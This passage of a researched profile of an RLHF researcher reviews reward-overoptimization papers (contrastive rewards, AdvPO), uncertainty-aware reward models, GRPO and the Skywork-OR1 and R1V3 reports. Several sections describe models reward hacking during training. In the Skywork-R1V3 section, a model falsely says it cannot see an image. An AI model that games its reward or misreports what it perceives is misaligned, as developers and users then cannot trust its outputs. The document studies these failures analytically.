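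Some of the improvement may come from a change in scale. Contrastive rewards are usually smaller than raw ones, so the researchers multiply them by the ratio of the two running averages. If raw rewards average 2.0 and contrastive ones 0.5, the multiplier is 4. A given improvement in the answer then counts four times as much against the KL penalty, which effectively weakens the penalty. The ratio is also risky at the start of training, when the policy is still the SFT model and the average contrastive reward, its denominator, is close to zero. A comparison with PPO at several strengths of KL penalty would have shown how much of the gain came from the subtraction itself.

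### AdvPO: preparing for the worst plausible reward

The third paper, led by Xiaoying Zhang and Jean-François Ton, came out the same month. The final version appeared at NeurIPS 2024 under a new title, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Its method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), estimates how far the reward model might be wrong, whereas contrastive rewards apply the same subtraction to every prompt.

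Other researchers had estimated this by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differed, but keeping several large models in memory during PPO is expensive. Zhang and colleagues use one. A reward model first turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the last-layer embedding e(x, y), and then multiplies them by a set of learned weights φ to get the score. The researchers assume that the embedding is good and that most of the error lies in the weights, which the model learned from a limited number of comparisons. Their measure of uncertainty is

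U(x, y) = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

The matrix M summarises the embeddings of all the answers in the preference data, and b sets how cautious the estimate is. Uncertainty is higher for answers that resemble fewer training examples.

For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the training data contains 99 answers with the embedding (1, 0) and three with (0, 1). Adding 1 to each count, a standard adjustment that keeps the matrix M invertible, gives M diagonal entries of 100 and 4. With b = 1, the uncertainty is √(1/100) = 0.1 for another common answer and √(1/4) = 0.5 for another rare one. Because the researchers can compute M⁻¹ in advance, calculating the uncertainty adds little computation during PPO.

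The proof that U bounds the error, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide neural network. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model during training, so standard results about linear models apply. Real reward models are finite, so the formula is a well-motivated estimate, not a guarantee. The researchers also ignore the constant and choose b by trial.

The definition of M has another weakness. Reward models learn only from differences between two answers, but M counts each answer separately. If both answers in every pair share some feature, the reward model can't learn from the comparisons how much weight to give it, yet M counts the feature each time it appears, so the uncertainty comes out low.

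#### Why it is less pessimistic

The usual way to use such an estimate is to deduct each answer's uncertainty from its reward. AdvPO instead looks for the single set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, among all those within a plausible distance of the learned ones, and trains the policy to do well under it:

max over policies, min over plausible φ: average reward of the policy's answers − average reward of reference answers − β × KL

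The reference answers can be any acceptable answers, such as the ones people preferred in the dataset. They give the policy a baseline to improve on and keep the worst case from being too pessimistic. The inner minimization can be solved exactly, so training doesn't need a separate search for the worst-case weights.

This is less pessimistic because one set of weights cannot be wrong in every direction at once. In the toy case without reference answers, if the policy writes two answers with embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1), deducting uncertainty answer by answer subtracts 0.5 from each. But an error in the second weight makes the reward model overrate one answer and underrate the other by the same amount. The average reward is unaffected, so AdvPO deducts nothing. In general, the uncertainty of the average embedding is never larger than the average of the separate uncertainties.

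Zhang and colleagues prove this inequality and conclude that AdvPO should produce better policies. That conclusion needs experimental evidence as well as the proof, because a method that deducts too much can be run with a smaller penalty.

#### What the experiments found

The first experiment used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. The researchers had it label the training data, flipped 30% of the labels at random and trained a smaller reward model on the result. They removed the KL penalty to make reward hacking as severe as possible. Under ordinary PPO, the smaller model's score kept rising while the larger model's score began to fall. AdvPO avoided most of that decline and stayed closer to the SFT model. The uncertainty estimate rose as the two reward models' scores diverged, and on summaries it tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three smaller reward models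 did.

For the second experiment, the team trained on real human preferences and used the same mix of GPT-4 and human judges as in the contrastive-rewards paper. AdvPO beat PPO by 31% to 20% on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 49% ties, and by 75% to 18% on Reddit summaries. The other comparisons help to explain the large result on summaries. This table gives AdvPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points:

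| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 11.0 | 57.0 |
| PPO with reference answers | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 6.0 | 57.0 |
| Answer-by-answer penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 11.5 | 37.0 |
| Answer-by-answer penalty, ensemble of three models | 12.5 | 57.0 |

Most of AdvPO's advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. When PPO had them too, AdvPO's margin fell from 57 points to 16, which could be chance with only 100 test prompts. Without the reference answers, AdvPO lost to the full method by as much as ordinary PPO did.

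The fairest test of the "less pessimistic" argument would compare AdvPO without reference answers to the answer-by-answer penalty, using the same uncertainty estimate for both. Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison. The indirect evidence is mixed. Measured against full AdvPO, the answer-by-answer penalty did better on summaries and slightly worse on dialogue.

The researchers also used different rules to choose the final models. For PPO, they took the version with the highest reward model score on validation prompts, a score that reward hacking could inflate. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. Some of AdvPO's lead may therefore come from a better choice of stopping point. Using the uncertainty estimate only to make that choice would be useful and take much less computation.

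## Baichuan, Skywork AI and stated views on alignment

At Baichuan, Shen kept working on how far to trust a reward model's scores. Two papers from October 2024 list him as third author, with a Baichuan affiliation, alongside his team leader Dong Yan. Both are almost certainly his, because one gives a company address for him and the other gives a contact address that differs by one letter from the one on his CV.

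On his homepage, Shen also mentions working on medical reasoning and reinforcement learning for code at Baichuan, but he names no papers from that work. Attributing code papers under his name takes particular care, because the Nanjing researcher's dblp entry also includes LeetCodeDataset, a collection of programming problems.

### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Lou and colleagues distinguish two reasons a reward score may be unreliable: people disagree about the answer, or the model has not learned enough to judge it. Their model rates several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and gives a mean and a variance for each instead of a single number. The reward is a weighted sum of these ratings. To detect missing knowledge, they train three copies of the model and take the largest gap between their scores. If the copies score an answer 2.1,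 2.0 and 0.4, the gap of 1.7 suggests that the score is unreliable, and developers can leave that answer out of training.

On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, the method raised one existing reward model's score from 84.4 to 89.9. Most of the gain came from the new training data, since a version with ordinary single-number outputs reached 88.3 on the same data. A stronger starting model, which had already been trained on that data, rose only from 92.5 to 92.9.

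The best-scoring version also has a problem in its loss. It draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises the squared distance from the human rating R. Averaged over the draws, that penalty is

(μ − R)² + variance

where μ is the predicted mean. The second term is smallest when the variance is zero, however much people disagree, so the variance is a doubtful measure of disagreement. The other version, trained by maximum likelihood, does fit the variance to the data, but it scored slightly below the single-number model from both starting points. The gap between the three copies doesn't have this problem. RewardBench accuracy can't show whether any of these uncertainty estimates are right, and *RewardUQ* (2026) treats that as a separate goal: a reward model's confidence bounds should also be well calibrated.

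### Logic problems with checkable steps

In the other Baichuan paper, *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replace human judges with a program. They build logic problems backwards, starting from a conclusion, splitting it into two premises that imply it, and then splitting those premises in turn. After N splits, the problem has N + 1 premises and takes N steps to solve. The terms are Greek letters or invented nouns, so a model can't reach the conclusion by common sense.

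Suppose the premises are "all A are B", "all B are C" and "all C are D", and the conclusion is "all A are D". A solver has to eliminate B and C, in either order. An answer that stops after deriving "all A are C" has eliminated only B, so its step score is 0.5. A separate score records whether the final conclusion is right. Because a guess on a true-or-false question is right about half the time, the step score helps distinguish reasoning from luck.

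The team turned these scores into preference pairs, trained a reward model on them and ran PPO. Reasoning improved on their own problems and on outside tests, and Li and colleagues found the step scores crucial to the gain. They kept a learned reward model so that they could mix in other preference data and protect the language model's general abilities. However, PPO can still exploit errors in the reward model, even though the scores used to train it come from exact rules.

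### Checked answers and GRPO

Skywork's reasoning work mostly did without a learned reward model. When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it, and this check has no length bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives software tests and proof checkers as other sources of such rewards. For Skywork-OR1, He and colleagues extract the final answer and score it 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. For code, they run test cases.

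The team also had to exclude proofs because their program could not check them. One checker they rejected lost exponents while reading answers, and their own code tests can fail a correct program when a problem has several valid outputs. The check also does not cover the reasoning. Some problems in the source data made no sense, such as one that asked which number is greater than 0.7 without listing any options. The model still produced the stored answer at least once in 16 attempts, perhaps by guessing or from memory.

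GRPO turns these ones and zeros into a training signal. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a hard problem than on an easy one. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and, unlike PPO, needs no value model.

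If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model can't learn from the group, so he and his colleagues dropped such groups during training. Before training, they also removed every problem that the starting model always or never solved. For their 32-billion-parameter model, this left about 37% of the problems.

The original GRPO formula has a length bias because it divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Shen and his colleagues removed the division for this reason.

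### Skywork-OR1

Shen calls himself a core contributor to Skywork-OR1. He is tenth of the report's 17 authors, and the report does not mark core contributors, so his exact role rests on his own account. About 2,700 of the project's 13,700 coding questions came from LeetCode, for which the report cites LeetCodeDataset, which his namesake worked on.

The team started from a family of DeepSeek models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. To save computation, they began training with a short limit on answer length and raised the limit later. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, this reached the same accuracy as using a long limit throughout and saved about 100 hours over 1,000 training steps.

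The short limit on answer length led to reward hacking, even though there was no reward model. At first, about 40% of one model's answers ran over the limit and scored 0, although some would have been correct if finished. The researchers tried leaving these answers out of the calculation. Accuracy among the finished answers rose, but more and more answers ran over the limit and overall accuracy fell, probably because unfinished answers were no longer penalized. The researchers then went back to scoring unfinished answers as wrong.

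Much of the report concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy collapses early, the answers in a group become nearly identical and learning stalls. The Fudan group had found an entropy bonus hard to tune in PPO. Shen and colleagues adjust the bonus's weight automatically, raising it by 0.005 per step while entropy is below 0.2 and lowering it while entropy is above 0.2. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that GRPO loses much of its exploration unless entropy is controlled in some way.

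They dropped the KL penalty, which had been central to PPO-max, because it held back later gains. The two choices are largely compatible, because a program that compares answers, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the policy's style changes.

These are the main results from May 2025, in percent. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming:

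| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek starting model, 32B | 72.9 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.2 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 |

The improvement over the starting model is clear, but the lead over Qwen3-32B on AIME is less than one point, and one question on a 30-question exam is worth 3.3 points. The abstract also seems to overstate the gain. It reports an average rise of 15.0 points, from 57.8 to 72.8, but the starting model's three scores in the table average 63.0, which makes the rise 9.8 points.

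Leading models have since moved from competition questions to open research problems, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Skywork-R1V3

Shen's role is easier to confirm for Skywork-R1V3, a 38-billion-parameter model that reasons about images and text. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* lists him first among the core contributors and as the contact. It lists Xuchen Song as project leader, which is consistent with Shen describing himself as tech lead.

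The team first fine-tuned an existing vision-language model on about 12,000 worked solutions from the predecessor model, R1V2, keeping only those with correct final answers. They then ran GRPO on 15,000 maths problems with images. Finally, they retrained only the connector, which links the image encoder to the language model, on 10,000 examples from 20 subjects.

The reward was 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format, so a wrong answer in the required format still earned 0.2. An answer counted as accurate if either fixed rules or a second language model accepted it. This gives credit to correct answers in unusual notation, but a wrong answer can also earn the accuracy reward if it fools the second model.

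The best-known result is on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. The abstract of *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* on Hugging Face reports a rise from 64.3% to 76.0%. The lower score is presumably that of the model the team started from, though the abstract doesn't name it. The score was 68.1% after the first stage, 74.5% after GRPO and 76.0% after connector tuning. If training did start at 64.3%, GRPO accounts for 6.4 of the 11.7 points gained. The gain over the previous release was much smaller, since *Skywork R1V2* (2025) had already reported 73.6% in April.

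On his homepage, Shen credits the rise to GRPO and curriculum learning, which usually means training on easier problems before harder ones. The technical report doesn't support crediting curriculum learning in that sense. When the team switched from ordinary to competition problems, the training reward kept rising but accuracy on ordinary problems fell significantly. Shen may be using "curriculum" more loosely, perhaps for the three stages.

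The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning is a comparison with further supervised fine-tuning, both using maths data. Fine-tuning raised the score on MathVista, a visual maths test, from 71.3% to 75.9%, but lowered the MMMU score from 68.1% to 65.4%. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, raised both scores, to 77.2% and 74.5%. R1V3 itself generated the fine-tuning examples, so the weaker result wasn't due to a weaker teacher.

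Checking only final answers left a fault in the model's reasoning. In 47 of 900 MMMU answers, the model wrote that it could not see the image, then discussed what it showed. It answered 51.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 77.3% of the rest. This statement may disrupt the reasoning, as the team believes, but it may also appear more often on hard questions.

### Later work and present role

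Shen is eighth of 15 authors on his latest known paper, *Skywork-R1V4* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The December 2025 model edits images and searches the web while it reasons. The team trained it only by supervised fine-tuning, on fewer than 30,000 examples. They describe reinforcement learning as costly and present doing without it as an advantage. This doesn't contradict the R1V3 comparison, in which the fine-tuning used only maths, but it shows that Skywork had not settled on one method.

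According to the June 2026 copy of his homepage, he leads work at Skywork on reinforcement learning for agents that carry out long tasks and on post-training multimodal models. His Hugging Face account also belongs to Skywork's organisation. There is no sign of a later move, though both pages might not show one from the second half of 2026.

### What he has said about alignment

Shen has written only briefly about alignment, on pages meant to present his work to employers and universities. On the CV from his ByteDance internship, he calls RLHF slow and expensive but sees "immense potential for AI alignment" in it. He expects the method to scale and to keep improving with human oversight. He also warns that reward models depend heavily on carefully chosen comparisons and that vague scalar scores can lead to reward hacking.

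By 2026 his emphasis had moved from human oversight to reliability, and the homepage doesn't mention human oversight. He wants training methods that hold up under "noisy, sparse, or gameable feedback" and models that are "harder to exploit and more dependable in real use". His listed interests include GRPO-style training, agents and countering reward gaming. Both documents present alignment mainly as an engineering problem of giving a model the right feedback.

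Neither page mentions catastrophic risk from AI or AI governance. That is weak evidence about his opinions, since a researcher could hold strong views on either subject and leave them off a professional profile.
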